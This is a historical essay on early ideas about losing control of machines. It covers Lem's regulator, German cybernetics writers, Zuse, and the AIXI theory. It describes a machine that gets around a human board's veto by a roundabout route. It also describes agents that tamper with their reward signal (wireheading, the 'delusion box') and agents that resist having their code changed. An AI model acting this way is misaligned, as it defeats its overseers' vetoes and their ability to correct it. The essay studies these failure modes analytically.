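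## Stanisław Lem on machines that govern

The Polish writer Stanisław Lem (1921–2006), best known in English for his novel *Solaris*, also put his dangerous machine in a capitalist economy, a prudent choice for an author in communist Poland. He went much further than Dneprov in explaining how people could lose control of a machine that does its job. His explanation takes up much of the fourth chapter of *Summa Technologiae* (1964), a long work on the future of technology. Joanna Zylinska's translation (University of Minnesota Press, 2013) is based on an edition that includes Lem's later changes, so parts of it were written after 1964. The main passages on governing machines probably date from the first edition, since Lem refers there to President Kennedy's failed health care plan as current politics.

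### Lem's way into cybernetics

Lem studied medicine but wanted to be a scientist. According to Culture.pl, he showed Choynowski a paper called "A Theory of the Brain's Workings". Choynowski criticized it harshly but liked Lem's enthusiasm and took him on as a student, and was then shocked to learn that he knew no English. *Cybernetyczne przygody Stanislawa Lema* (2025), a study of Lem's involvement with cybernetics, places him in Choynowski's seminar from 1948 to 1950. There he read Wiener's books and learned English from them, as Majewski relates in *Excerpts from Between an Animal and a Machine* (2019), so he can't count as an independent source of the ideas in them. Hardly anyone has studied his later dealings with other Polish cyberneticists, so what he learned from them is less clear.

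In 1957 Lem published *Dialogues*, a book about cybernetics modelled on the philosopher George Berkeley's *Three Dialogues between Hylas and Philonous*. He later said it reflected an "almost limitless cognitive optimism", according to the description on READO's page for the book. Majewski reads it as an attempt to build a theory of society in cybernetic terms. So Lem was already thinking of societies as systems with regulators three years before Wiener's essay in *Science*. In *Summa* he asked what would happen if the regulator were a machine.

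### An intelligence amplifier

Lem thought people would need very capable machines because science would run short of scientists. The number of scientists doubled every ten years, he wrote, while the number of discoveries doubled only every thirty. Eventually science would run out of recruits, and he expected its growth to slow within thirty to seventy years. He thought machines could delay the crisis, and that machines far more intelligent than scientists might end it.

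Lem called such a machine an intelligence amplifier. It would multiply a person's intelligence as a crane multiplies its operator's strength. He gave the average IQ as 100 to 110 and the highest as about 180 to 190. An amplifier that multiplied intelligence as much as industrial machinery multiplies a worker's strength would have an IQ of 10,000. The figure isn't literal, because IQ compares one person with other people, and multiplying it by a hundred has no clear meaning.

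Lem thought people could design a machine cleverer than themselves if they gave up trying to understand it. If the designer writes the machine's program, the program limits how intelligent it can be, and Lem compared getting past that limit to lifting oneself up by one's own hair. He gave the example of someone who jumps over a ditch without first calculating the pull of gravity and the force of his muscles. The jumper's brain does something equivalent, which he could never write down. Lem also described an experiment in which ciliates, which are single-celled creatures, swallowed powdered iron with their food, so that a magnetic field changed how they moved. Nobody could have drawn a plan of even one ciliate, yet the colony worked as a system that responded to signals.

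Cyberneticists call a device a black box if they know its inputs and outputs but not what happens in between. In Lem's version even the designer doesn't know, and doesn't need to as long as the results are good. The box also learns from its mistakes and may respond differently when the same situation recurs. Lem thus made the weaker superintelligence argument, which doesn't involve machines designing their own successors. He tied this to the claim that people will probably get machines cleverer than themselves only by building machines they don't understand.

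### A steel mill that does its job too well

Lem took his first example of a black box in charge from Stafford Beer, a British pioneer of management cybernetics. Beer had proposed a steel mill with a "brain" that would reorganise production whenever the price of coal or the demand for steel changed, keeping the mill in balance like a living organism. Some experts objected that the mill had no "religion". An organism's only standard is its own survival, if necessary at the expense of other organisms. This left open whether the mill might devour its competitors. It was also unclear whether the mill should turn itself into a plastics factory if people stopped needing steel, and whether it would do so for profit or for the good of society.

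Beer answered that a board of owners would sit above the brain and make the general decisions. Lem thought this only hid the problem, because the brain would still lay off workers and cut wages whenever the best organisation of the mill required it. Once rival firms also had brains, the mills would no longer regulate themselves if each brain needed a manager's approval for every decision with moral consequences. But if the brains acted alone, the country's economy might collapse because one of them was performing "its set task too well, by bankrupting all its competitors".

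Lem then considered the obvious fix of writing labour law into every brain's program. This would protect the workers, but a brain that can't save money at their expense may press harder on competitors or on steelmakers abroad, shifting the damage onto people the law doesn't cover. Wiener's bottle factory example was simpler, because the owner could have stopped the damage by noticing the unsold bottles in time.

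### The regulator and the drinking water

Lem next imagined a higher black box that would govern all the others and enforce labour law, fair competition and full employment. Its goal would be a balanced economy with a high standard of living. His main example shows how this could go wrong.

1. The regulator forecasts that the population will grow faster than the economy can provide for it, so living standards will fall.
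2. It receives information about a chemical that does no harm to health but leaves women able to conceive on only several days a year, down from more than a hundred.
3. It plans to put small doses in the water supply. The plan can work only in secret, since people who knew about it would drink from wells and rivers.
4. Its builders have prepared for this. They have programmed it to publish every change it intends to make, and a human advisory board can stop it. The board stops the plan.
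5. The forecast hasn't changed, so the regulator looks for other ways to slow population growth. It tries to make people marry later and to give small families economic advantages. If that isn't enough, it tries something more roundabout.
6. A medicine against tooth decay happens to cause a genetic mutation. The mutation has no effect on fertility by itself, but it lowers fertility when it meets a second mutation, which comes from a popular medicine against baldness.
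7. The regulator knows nothing about genes. It detects that population growth slows as more people take the tooth medicine, so it promotes the medicine.
8. It reports the correlation to the board. The board's scientists test the tooth medicine on animals and find no effect on fertility, because animals don't take anything for baldness.

The regulator thus gets the result that the board had vetoed, and the board has no grounds for a second veto.

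The regulator pursues the high standard of living that everyone wanted. Its goal leaves out people's wish to decide for themselves how many children to have, so it sacrifices that wish. This is the value-specification argument. Lem also held that better wording would not be enough, because no programmer could list every bad outcome in advance. For example, he imagined that after a hundred years prosperity might come with a short tail on every sixth child.

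The board fails even though its members do their jobs properly. Few plans look as alarming as a drug in the water supply, so the members usually can't tell whether to intervene. If they intervene too often, the regulator can't regulate anything. Lem also questioned whose interests such a board would represent. Above all, a veto removes one method but leaves the goal in place. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, later called the result the "nearest unblocked strategy", in which a machine forbidden one harmful action turns to the most similar action that isn't forbidden.

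The regulator obeys its duty to report, but this doesn't help because it has no information about the two mutations to give the board. Lem insisted that the regulator was merely a device that searches for correlations, not cunning or devilish.

The story's genetics are weak. Lem says the mutations are recessive, so they would take generations to spread widely enough to affect the birth rate. The regulator would therefore have no correlation to detect when it first needed one. Lem admitted the example was crude but pointed to thalidomide, a sedative that had recently caused severe birth defects. The argument depends only on there being a useful correlation whose cause nobody understands, and such correlations are common.

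Lem also objected that even a regulator that worked perfectly at first, with the same goals as the people it governed, could later come into conflict with them because a society's goals change. Kolmogorov had pointed out that the purposes of machines might change, whereas in Lem's example it is people's purposes that change. Lem recommended using black boxes only as models for scientists to experiment on, and leaving every decision to people.

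### Controllers who only think they control

In the last part of the chapter, "Doubts and Antinomies", Lem was much less confident that people could follow this advice. He cited a journal from 1966 there, so he wrote at least some of it after the first edition.

Lem rejects the hopeful view that people will always be able to understand what a cleverer machine is doing, as children can understand geometry they could not have invented. A machine's theory of society might have so many variables that nobody could keep them all in mind, and every simplification would leave something out. Time is also a problem. Lem wrote that a bacterium would divide hundreds of times while someone read a complete description of it.

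Lem then imagines machines that coordinate the economies of whole continents, with a planetary coordinator above them and people who check the decisions. These people can't follow the calculations, so they rely on machines of their own. Those machines may reach a different answer without malfunctioning, because they gave different weights to conflicting needs. The human controller then has no basis for choosing and can only toss a coin, so Lem writes that he "is not really controlling anything; he only thinks he is".

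Lem expected that a law against machines too complex for people to check would fail, because a growing economy would need them. He also thought that a machine coordinator that could only give advice might end up in charge. People who overruled it would find that its advice had been better, and after several painful lessons they would stop.

In Lem's version of the control argument, people lose control by becoming dependent on machines, as they do in Butler's letter. The machines never resist. Lem's human controllers keep their posts but have nothing left to decide, whereas Good's advice-giving machine eventually replaced its operators. The weakest step in Lem's argument is his economic assumption that an advanced society can't do without such machines. He supports it mainly by comparing society to a living body, which would die if it stopped regulating billions of processes at once.

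### What Lem borrowed and what he added

Lem credited Ashby with the intelligence amplifier, which Ashby had compared to mechanical power in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (1956). As Ashby's editors summarise the comparison, people gained their great advance in strength from the steam engine, not from breeding burlier slaves. Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, which Lem cites, covers "Black Box theory", which deals with systems that people can observe only in part. Lem took both the steel mill example and the defence of it from Beer. He wrote that Wiener had exactly the harm that such regulators might do in mind in a chapter added to the new edition of *Cybernetics*.

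Lem was probably also influenced indirectly by Dubarle, whose governing machine Wiener had discussed in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, though Lem doesn't mention this influence in the chapter. He calls his highest regulator a kind of "ruling machine" and suggests that it would try to reduce the number of intelligent people because they are harder to regulate, which resembles Dubarle's point about predictable citizens. But Lem could have reached this idea himself by reasoning about regulation.

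Lem added substantially to Wiener's argument. Wiener had worried about machines that people could not interrupt or inspect in time. Lem started from a new premise, that people could see every plan in advance and stop any of them, and described how the harm could happen anyway. His points about rules that shift the damage elsewhere, and about controllers who need machines to check machines, also go beyond what Wiener had argued.

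Lem learned of the danger from Wiener, but he then tested it against several remedies, from a board of owners to an outright ban. On Goldman's account, someone who tests a borrowed idea in this way can add evidence without being independent. It is hard to say how much evidence Lem added, because he tested the remedies only in his imagination and chose examples in which they failed.

### Machines without ambition

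Unlike many later writers on AI risk, Lem did not expect a sufficiently capable machine to seek power. He called the revolt of the machines an old satanic myth and wrote that "no Intelligence Amplifier will turn into an Electronic Antichrist". He thought people believed the myth because they imagined machines thinking like humans. In his view, egoism and the desire for power belong to persons, and his regulators were not persons.

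Omohundro and Bostrom could agree with all of that and still expect trouble, because instrumental convergence doesn't depend on a machine's personality. Lem's regulator shows a little of this convergence when it works around the veto and reduces the number of difficult citizens. Lem did not ask whether the regulator might also weaken the advisory board, but by his own account of how it works, it would if it found that the economy was steadier under a weak board. So a machine's lack of egoism does not justify his confidence that it won't take power.

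Lem returned to the question in *Golem XIV*, a work of fiction in the form of lectures by a supercomputer. He published the first part in 1973 and a longer version in 1981. The American military builds the computer as a strategist and tries to give it suitable values, but it has no interest in military supremacy and refuses to do the work. Instead, it lectures people on evolution and the limits of the human mind, and shows no wish to rule them. Its makers have failed to give it the goal they intended, as in the value-specification argument, but the failure does little harm. Lem imagined that a machine could become intelligent enough to outgrow the goals its makers gave it. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis gives no reason to expect that greater intelligence would make a machine's goals harmless. Because *Golem XIV* is fiction, it can illustrate Lem's view but isn't evidence for it.

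### Readers in English

Lem can hardly have influenced the main English-language arguments through *Summa*. The complete English translation came out 49 years after the original and only a year before Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The online encyclopedia article "Summa Technologiae" lists an earlier translation by Frank Prengel, but only of fragments, including parts of the fourth chapter. Zylinska retells Lem's anecdote about a young woman who tried to translate the book and gave up, and quotes his complaint that it "sank without a trace". Lem is also missing from Muehlhauser's incomplete list of early ideas.

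His fiction reached English readers much sooner. In 1981 Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett included three of his pieces in *The Mind's I*, an anthology about minds and selves. One of them, "Non Serviam", develops another idea from the fourth chapter of *Summa*, in which scientists create thinking beings inside a computer and study their beliefs about their creator. *Golem XIV* followed in English in 1984. Writers on AI could therefore have known Lem's name and his views on artificial minds. But neither work contains the steel mill or the regulator, so readers could not have learned his argument about the human veto from them.

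Some recent readers have praised Lem's foresight. The blog post *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop* quotes his passage on the black box and credits him with seeing that evolved designs would do better than systems of fixed rules. This later praise doesn't show that he influenced anyone who built or studied such systems. The evidence of influence is firmer for his teacher Choynowski, whom Good credited two years before *Summa* appeared.

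## West German writers on machines that surpass humans, 1950s and 1960s

While Stanisław Lem was working out how people could lose control of a machine that does its job, several West German writers were asking whether machines could surpass the human mind. Some thought machines might, but few asked what would happen to people if they did.

Cybernetics reached West German writers early. Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings* came out in German in 1952, six years before the Russian edition. Even before that, the philosopher Max Bense (1951) used Galileo's ball on a slope to argue, in *Kybernetik oder Die Metatechnik einer neuen Maschine*, that the same process can take place in thought and in a machine. A volume edited by Hagner and Hörl dates the wide influence of cybernetics on science and society from the mid-1950s. German engineers also had their own control engineering to draw on. Hermann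 Schmidt's collected texts include an essay on its economic, social and cultural effects and a piece on Wiener's death.

### Steinbuch's learning machines

Karl Steinbuch, a physicist by training, headed development at the Stuttgart computer firm Standard Elektrik Lorenz before he became a professor in Karlsruhe in 1958. His popular book *Automat und Mensch* ("Automaton and Man", 1961) was a bestseller and reached its fourth edition in 1971. Aumann (2007) quotes its main claims in *Kybernetik als technisch bedingte Wissenschaft und als wissensbasierte Technologie*.

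1. The mental functions that people can observe consist of taking in, processing, storing and giving out information.
2. Nobody has shown that explaining them requires anything beyond physics.
3. Machines already perform some functions that people had recently considered a human monopoly.
4. Building a technical system as large and complex as the human nervous system is a matter of effort, and no principle rules it out.

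This argument supports the first step of the superintelligence argument, but only up to human level. Steinbuch also wrote that engineers could not equal the brain's performance, reliability and efficiency, which is hard to reconcile with the fourth claim. He went further in 1971, writing that computers might "possibly" become more intelligent than humans.

His own research concerned machines that learn. In a lecture in June 1959 he described an automaton with an internal model of the outside world. Before acting, it would try out actions in the model, then carry out only the one that produced the desired reaction. Computer memories were still too small for a model of anything complicated, but he expected that to change. In 1962 he added that learning automata could improve themselves by "mutation and selection" of their programs, the same process by which living things had developed mental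 abilities. He said they would arrive at ways of working that their builder had never thought of.

Steinbuch first tried to build such learning into a machine with a circuit he called the Lernmatrix (learning matrix), modelled on Pavlov's conditioned reflex. In its learning phase, the circuit received sets of signals along with their meanings, such as the features of a printed letter and the letter's name. It could then produce the name from the features, or the features from the name. A later version linked two or more of these circuits and adapted to its surroundings according to a scale of values fixed in advance.

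Wiener's warning about misstated purposes applies to that scale. Steinbuch had described most of what the value-specification argument requires: a fixed scale, machines that find their own methods, and Darwinian selection, which had alarmed Dneprov's characters. But Aumann does not mention Steinbuch worrying about a wrong scale or an uncontrollable automaton. In a 1960 letter to an SEL director, Steinbuch recommended the Lernmatrix as a "magic wand" for learning but admitted that he could hardly name an immediate use for it.

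Steinbuch stressed the opposite danger, that Germans would have too little to do with computers. According to Aumann, he used *Die informierte Gesellschaft* (1966), *Falsch programmiert* (1968) and *Programm 2000* (1970) to campaign for a more favourable view of science and technology. In the subtitle of the second book, he accuses society of failing in the present and in the face of the future. In 1967 a regional newspaper reported his warning that German industry would become less competitive if the country gave up research on data processing.

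### His critics

The American Mortimer Taube, whose attack on the idea of thinking machines appeared in German in 1966, accused cyberneticists of circular reasoning because they "discovered" what they had already assumed. Steinbuch's Lernmatrix was open to this charge. He had based it on a rough idea of how the brain works, without studying much physiology, and then used its performance as evidence that brains and machines process information in the same way.

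The objection weakens Steinbuch's theory of human beings more than his forecast about machines. A machine can outdo people at a task without working as they do, and Steinbuch himself said that brains and computers had almost nothing in common except that both produced results one could call mental. A bigger problem for the forecast was that his machine, the Lernmatrix, didn't do much. SEL gave up on it in November 1961, and no other company took it on. In interviews more than forty years later, the computer scientist Friedrich L. Bauer still called it humbug, and the biologist Bernhard Hassenstein denied that it could model intelligence.

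In 1971, Steinbuch conceded that the hopes of the 1950s remained unfulfilled and that some resignation had set in. But he saw no reason to think that research on machine intelligence would suddenly meet an insurmountable obstacle, and he expected large general-purpose computers to succeed where special circuits had not. His argument is a fair reply to the claim that intelligent machines are impossible, but it is not a reason to expect them by any particular date.

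Steinbuch had little influence on later German research into artificial neural networks. When the field revived in the mid-1980s, Aumann writes, knowledge flowed only from the United States to Europe, and nobody referred to Steinbuch's Lernmatrix. The electrical engineer Wolfgang Hilberg blamed colleagues who read only the English-language literature. So a German student of the 1980s could have encountered superhuman machines as an American idea, although a German bestseller had discussed machine intelligence a generation earlier.

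### Helmar Frank and the teaching machines

The mathematician and philosopher Helmar Frank was Steinbuch's assistant from 1961 to 1963. He wrote that he and Steinbuch wanted to replace people in certain mental tasks by the simplest technical means possible, rather than imitate organisms closely. In 1963 he founded an institute for cybernetics at a teacher training college in Berlin, where his group analysed lessons mathematically and developed machines to give them.

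These machines had to adapt by themselves to classroom situations that nobody could foresee, which Aumann presents as a design problem and not as a source of alarm. Frank's circle did discuss the social effects of automation. The political journal APuZ (1965) cites H. G. Schachtschabel's chapter on automation's social and economic consequences, in a volume on cybernetic machines that Frank edited in 1964. People can worry about such consequences without imagining a machine that escapes its operators, so the chapter is no evidence that the group held the control argument.

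### Günther's machine that never becomes an "I"

Gotthard Günther approached the subject from German philosophy. In *Das Bewusstsein der Maschinen* ("The Consciousness of Machines", 1957), he argued that computers had upset a distinction Western thought had relied on since the Greeks.

1. Traditional logic has two values, and philosophers used it to divide reality into things and minds, with nothing in between.
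2. Wiener had written that information is neither matter nor energy. Günther added that it isn't mind either.
3. If engineers can reproduce a function such as memory in a machine, that function never belonged to the mind in the strict sense. It belongs to a third region, which Günther called process.
4. Engineers can go on moving functions into this region without ever reaching a limit. The machine becomes more and more like a mind but never becomes an "I".

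He relied partly on Ashby for the last step. Someone may convince me that I saw an illusion or a dream, but no evidence could convince me that nobody was having the experience.

Günther's distinction gives people no protection against a capable machine. He saw no fixed limit to how mindlike a machine's observable behaviour could become, and he reserved for humans only an inner life, which would not help them switch the machine off. However, he did not treat the matter as a contest. In the preface to the second edition, dated July 1963, he mocked Soviet-bloc authors for insisting that humans must always be superior to machines, which he found an odd claim for materialists. He considered it meaningless to ask whether humans would still be superior to a machine with fully reflexive consciousness, and thought the question badly posed.

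The same preface mentions that some Russian cyberneticists wanted to bring human society and its future under cybernetic control. This idea, like Dubarle's governing machine, is about people using machines to control other people.

Günther is a doubtful example of a West German writer. He first gave the lecture on which the book is based in Hamburg and Stuttgart in the winter of 1955–56, but he wrote the next part in Chicago and prepared the second edition at the University of Illinois, where the US Air Force supported the research. He cited Wiener, Ashby and the American neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch, and complained that cybernetic questions raised abroad still had too little influence on logic in Germany. He added ideas about what a self is, which came from Kant, Fichte, Hegel and Schelling.

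Günther also knew American stories about robots. *Die Neuauflage von Das Bewußtsein der Maschinen*, an introduction to a later edition, reports that the editor John W. Campbell drew his attention to American science fiction and that Günther published a four-volume German series of it in 1952. For the German edition of Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot*, a book of stories about robots whose built-in rules have unexpected results, he wrote a commentary on how the idea of a machine had changed. *Die "zweite" Maschine* starts that history with a stone thrown at a fleeing animal. The editors of *Homunkulus versus Robot* (2013), a collection of Günther's shorter texts on robots, suggest reading them beside Wiener's *God and Golem, Inc.* Some of these texts are older than Wiener's book, but Günther already knew from Asimov's stories the idea that machines could obey their rules and still cause trouble.

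Günther's book had few readers at first, though its title became a catchphrase. The website vordenker, which publishes his work, gives print runs of 3,000 copies in 1957 and 2,000 in 1963. Recent interest in Günther still centers on his own question. Vogd and Harth reassess him in light of ChatGPT and ask whether an AI system can count as a subject.

### A magazine writer asks who is master

Wolfgang Baranowsky's *Der Mensch und die kybernetische Maschine (I)*, published in a West German monthly in 1963, explained cybernetics to general readers and asked whether people might lose their mastery over the robot. He raised the question because a program contains only a task and some facts, and the machine finds its own way to the result, often because the scientists don't know the way themselves. He compared the machine to a ship's pilot, who carries out the captain's order but has wide discretion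 in how to do so.

Baranowsky took the worry from Wiener and repeated Wiener's points about the clever slave and the sorcerer's apprentice. His example was an American air defence computer that checked radar reports, weighed the military risk and could put the atomic forces on alert. He wrote that the President would formally decide on war, but the real decision had passed to a machine without a conscience.

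Baranowsky seems to have read Günther as well. Both men quote the same passage by Bense, which ranks the invention of large mathematical machines above that of the atomic bomb, and both cut it at the same place. Baranowsky discusses Günther's theory later in the article, so he very probably copied the quotation from him. The two quotations are therefore not independent West German judgments of the importance of computers, since both repeat Bense's.

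He gave a reassuring answer to the question about mastery. He argued that a machine has no self-awareness, so it can't feel obligations or form values, and that without values it will remain a slave even if it becomes as creative as Einstein. He thought robots could seize power only if human beings lost their sense of good and evil. He quoted the East German philosopher Georg Klaus in support, who held that thinking differs in quality from anything a machine does. Kol'man had relied on the same Marxist principle in Moscow.

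Baranowsky's machine chooses its own means and has no goals beyond its task, which are the main premises of the value-specification argument. Wiener concluded from these premises that the task had to be the right one, whereas Baranowsky concluded that the machine would remain subordinate to humans. He reached this conclusion because he thought a machine would take over only if it wanted to, even though he had just said that the air defence computer was dangerous without wanting anything.

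He also conceded that people would keep their mastery only as long as they had more freedom than machines, and he found that freedom in imagination. His example was a composer who, while thinking about the stars, suddenly decides to slow down a movement of a violin sonata. He was sure that no computer would ever have such an idea. This part of his reassurance depends on that prediction about machines being right.

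### Zuse's wire

The engineer Konrad Zuse's case is different because he began building computers in Berlin in the 1930s, before cybernetics existed. He was largely cut off from British and American work, and when he started he had not heard of Charles Babbage, the nineteenth-century English designer of calculating machines. His memoir, *Der Computer. Mein Lebenswerk*, reportedly describes how he hesitated over a single wire that would have let a machine's results alter its program.

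The design of Zuse's early machines explains why one wire could matter. In *Sixty Years of Computation*, Rojas (1996) used a patent application and a simulation of the machines' logic to reconstruct the Z1 and the Z3, which Zuse designed between 1936 and 1941. Both read their instructions one after another from a punched tape, separate from the memory that held the numbers. Anyone who inspected the tape could list every operation in advance, even without knowing the numbers. If results could change the instructions, the list would depend on calculations not yet done, and running the machine might be the quickest way to learn what it would do.

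If Zuse saw this during the war and drew back, his case would be a strong candidate for independent origin, because Wiener's *Cybernetics* wasn't published until 1948. But Zuse wrote the memoir decades later, when Wiener's warnings had long been available in German. People easily read later debates into their own past, and an engineer who had left out a feature for lack of parts or time might sincerely remember the omission as caution. Some historians also think one of his early patent applications describes a machine that keeps its program and data together in changeable storage. If they are right, he had considered the arrangement early, but the design doesn't show that it frightened him. A letter or notebook from before 1948 that mentioned both the wire and the fear would be much better evidence than the memoir.

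Even if Zuse did hesitate during the war, this would show only that he anticipated part of the control argument. He would have expected people to lose track of what a machine was doing once its results could change its instructions. Wiener later drew a similar conclusion from the checkers program. The hesitation would not show that Zuse expected such a machine to become more capable than people, or to do harm that they could not stop.

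## Universal AI theory from Switzerland and its use in alignment research

Around 2000, researchers at IDSIA, an artificial intelligence institute near Lugano, Switzerland, mathematically defined the best possible learning machine. Unlike Steinbuch and Zuse, who built machines and speculated about what later ones might do, they left aside whether anyone could build theirs. Two of them, Jürgen Schmidhuber and Marcus Hutter, were German. Shane Legg, a New Zealander, joined them as a doctoral student in 2003. AI risk researchers later used the theory to work out what a machine that pursued reward perfectly would do.

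Hutter began this work before he moved to Lugano. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (April 2000) lists a Munich address for him, and *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (December 2000) lists one at IDSIA.

### American and Soviet ingredients

The theory combines a method of predicting with a method of deciding. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) traces the prediction method to the American Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1964. Solomonoff's method considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far and gives shorter programs more weight.

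This is closely related to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. A million alternating zeros and ones have low complexity because a short loop prints them, but a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it. The measure is named after Andrei Kolmogorov, who had lectured on "Automata and Life" in Moscow. He and Solomonoff reached it independently in the 1960s, so one ingredient of the theory is itself a multiple discovery.

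The decision-making half of Hutter's theory goes back to John von Neumann and the American mathematician Richard Bellman. In their approach, a planner judges an action by its immediate result plus the value of the best actions that could follow. Legg's doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), explains why Hutter needed both prediction and decision-making. Solomonoff's predictor only observes, as an astronomer observes the planets, but an agent such as a chess player also chooses actions that affect what it observes next.

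### AIXI

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) called the combined model AIXI and argued that it was "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible". At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. It chooses its next action as follows.

1. It finds every program that, given its past actions, would have produced exactly the percepts it has received.
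2. It gives each program a weight of 2 to the minus program length, so each extra bit halves the weight.
3. It uses the programs to predict the rewards that would follow from each possible action, and averages the predictions by weight.
4. It takes the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming that it will also choose the best action at every later step.

In notation close to that of Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, the action at step t is

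aₜ = argmax{aₜ} Σ{eₜ} max{aₜ₊₁} Σ{eₜ₊₁} … max{aₘ} Σ{eₘ} (rₜ + … + rₘ) × Σ{p} 2^(−ℓ(p))

The braces show what each operation ranges over, and the other symbols have these meanings.

- a is an action, e is a percept, and r is the reward contained in that percept.
- t is the current step and m is the last step that counts.
- Σ adds up the terms for all possibilities, max takes the largest value, and argmax picks the action that gives the largest value.
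- p is a program and ℓ(p) is its length in bits. The last sum covers every p that outputs the percepts e₁ to eₘ when a fixed universal computer runs it with the actions a₁ to aₘ as input.

Suppose only two programs fit the history, one 3 bits long and the other 5. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, a ratio of 4 to 1, so AIXI gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. AIXI can press a red or a blue button. Both programs predict a reward of 0.5 for red. The short program predicts a reward of 0.3 for blue, and the long one predicts a reward of 1.

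With one press left, red is worth 0.5 and blue is worth 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.44, so AIXI presses red. With two presses left, it starts with blue. Pressing red twice would give a total of 1.0, but pressing blue first reveals which program is right. If the short program is right, which has probability 0.8, AIXI gets 0.3 and then switches to red for 0.5, a total of 0.8. If the long program is right, it presses blue again and gets a total of 2. The expected total from starting with blue is therefore 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.04. AIXI experiments when the expected gain from the information exceeds the reward it gives up, even though nobody programmed it to explore.

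Hutter also proved, as Legg reports, that no agent can do at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one.

### A measure of intelligence and a machine that rewrites itself

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned the theory into a measure of how intelligent any agent is. The formula is

Υ(π) = Σ{μ} 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent's way of choosing actions, μ is a computable environment, K(μ) is its Kolmogorov complexity, and V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward there, scaled to at most 1. An environment with a complexity of 5 bits can add up to 1/32 to the score, while one with 20 bits can add only about a millionth. An agent therefore can't make up for failing at simple tasks by doing well at a few complex ones.

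The measure doesn't depend on whether a reward is worth pursuing. An agent that fills the world with paperclips gets the maximum score in an environment that rewards paperclips. This matches Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, but the formula isn't evidence for the thesis, because Legg and Hutter separated intelligence from goals in their definition.

In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, a 2011 interview, Schmidhuber describes his Gödel machine, a precise design for a self-improving program that he published in 2003. The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a second program that searches for proofs. It can rewrite any part of itself, including the proof searcher, but only after proving that the change is useful according to its current utility function, a formula that scores outcomes. Unlike Good's machine, which designs its successor, the Gödel machine rewrites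 itself. The proof requirement protects its current goal, including any mistake in it.

### Seizing the reward

Hutter designed AIXI as an ideal, but its goal gives it a reason to tamper with its reward sensor. Suppose the earlier example also has a green button that short-circuits the sensor so that it always reads 1. Once AIXI has learned what the button does, it will press green, because green gives more reward than red and the formula adds up rewards regardless of where they come from. Researchers call this wireheading. It illustrates the value-specification argument, since the makers want a task done but the machine's actual goal is a high sensor reading.

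According to LessWrong, the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a mailing-list post, apparently from January 2005, that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel and so would not do what its users were trying to train it to do. He seems to have made this point before anyone at IDSIA published on it.

Mark Ring of IDSIA and Laurent Orseau, who worked in Paris, analysed the problem in more detail in their 2011 paper *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. They gave four AIXI-like agents access to a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its percepts before they reach it. They assumed that each agent had explored enough to be fairly confident that the box existed.

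| Agent | What it maximises | Does it keep using the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | Its reward signal | Yes, to set the reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal defined by its observations | Yes, to show itself the goal achieved |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its percepts | Yes, to make them predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | What it learns about its environment | No, because the box hides the environment |

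They calculated how confident the reinforcement-learning agent has to be that the box exists before it will use it. P is the probability the agent gives to the box existing, and r is its average reward for working honestly. Using the box has an expected reward of at least P, since the box gives a reward of 1 if it exists. Working honestly has an expected reward of at most P × r + (1 − P), which assumes that the agent would always get the full reward in a world without the box. The agent will therefore use the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r), if not before. An agent that averages 0.5 from honest work will use it by the time it is two-thirds sure the box exists, and one that averages 0.9 will do so by the time it is about 91 per cent sure.

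Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the only possible replacement is a "simpleton" program that sets the box to give no reward. The best reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like an agent whose sole goal is to preserve its own code, because the box gives reward only while that code operates it. Unlike Lucian's pestle, this agent has a reason to resist interference, which comes from its goal of getting reward, not from a separate survival instinct.

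Ring and Orseau called most of their results "statements" with "arguments", not theorems with proofs. The results also depend heavily on the choice of goal, since an agent that maximises a signal will prefer a shortcut to that signal. The knowledge-seeking agent is also very capable and has access to the box, but it doesn't cheat, so capability alone doesn't explain the cheating.

*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of AIXI-like agents, includes an example of wireheading. Its designers built the example to illustrate the argument, so it adds little evidence that other systems will wirehead.

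One possible remedy is to change how the agent interprets rewards. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, proposed an agent that treats rewards as evidence about a utility function it is trying to learn. A reward the agent has tampered with provides no such evidence. Everitt and Hutter also restricted which actions the agent could take, and showed that this could remove the incentive to wirehead. They defined the restriction in terms of the agent's own beliefs, so designers don't have to list every kind of tampering in advance, but the protection depends on those beliefs being suitable.

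Another proposal defines utility over the agent's model of the world instead of over its percepts. The agent then gains nothing by faking a percept if its model shows that the world hasn't changed. This requires an accurate model, but *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* argues that an agent with a bad model will fail in much simpler ways, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

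Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, identified a difficulty in learning goals from rewards. Suppose people send an agent a large reward whenever they are satisfied with the state of the world. The agent could conclude that the reward reflects the state of the world, or that sending the reward is itself what satisfied people. Both explanations fit everything it has observed, and they make different predictions only if someone interferes with the signal. An agent that tests this will find that interfering brings it reward.

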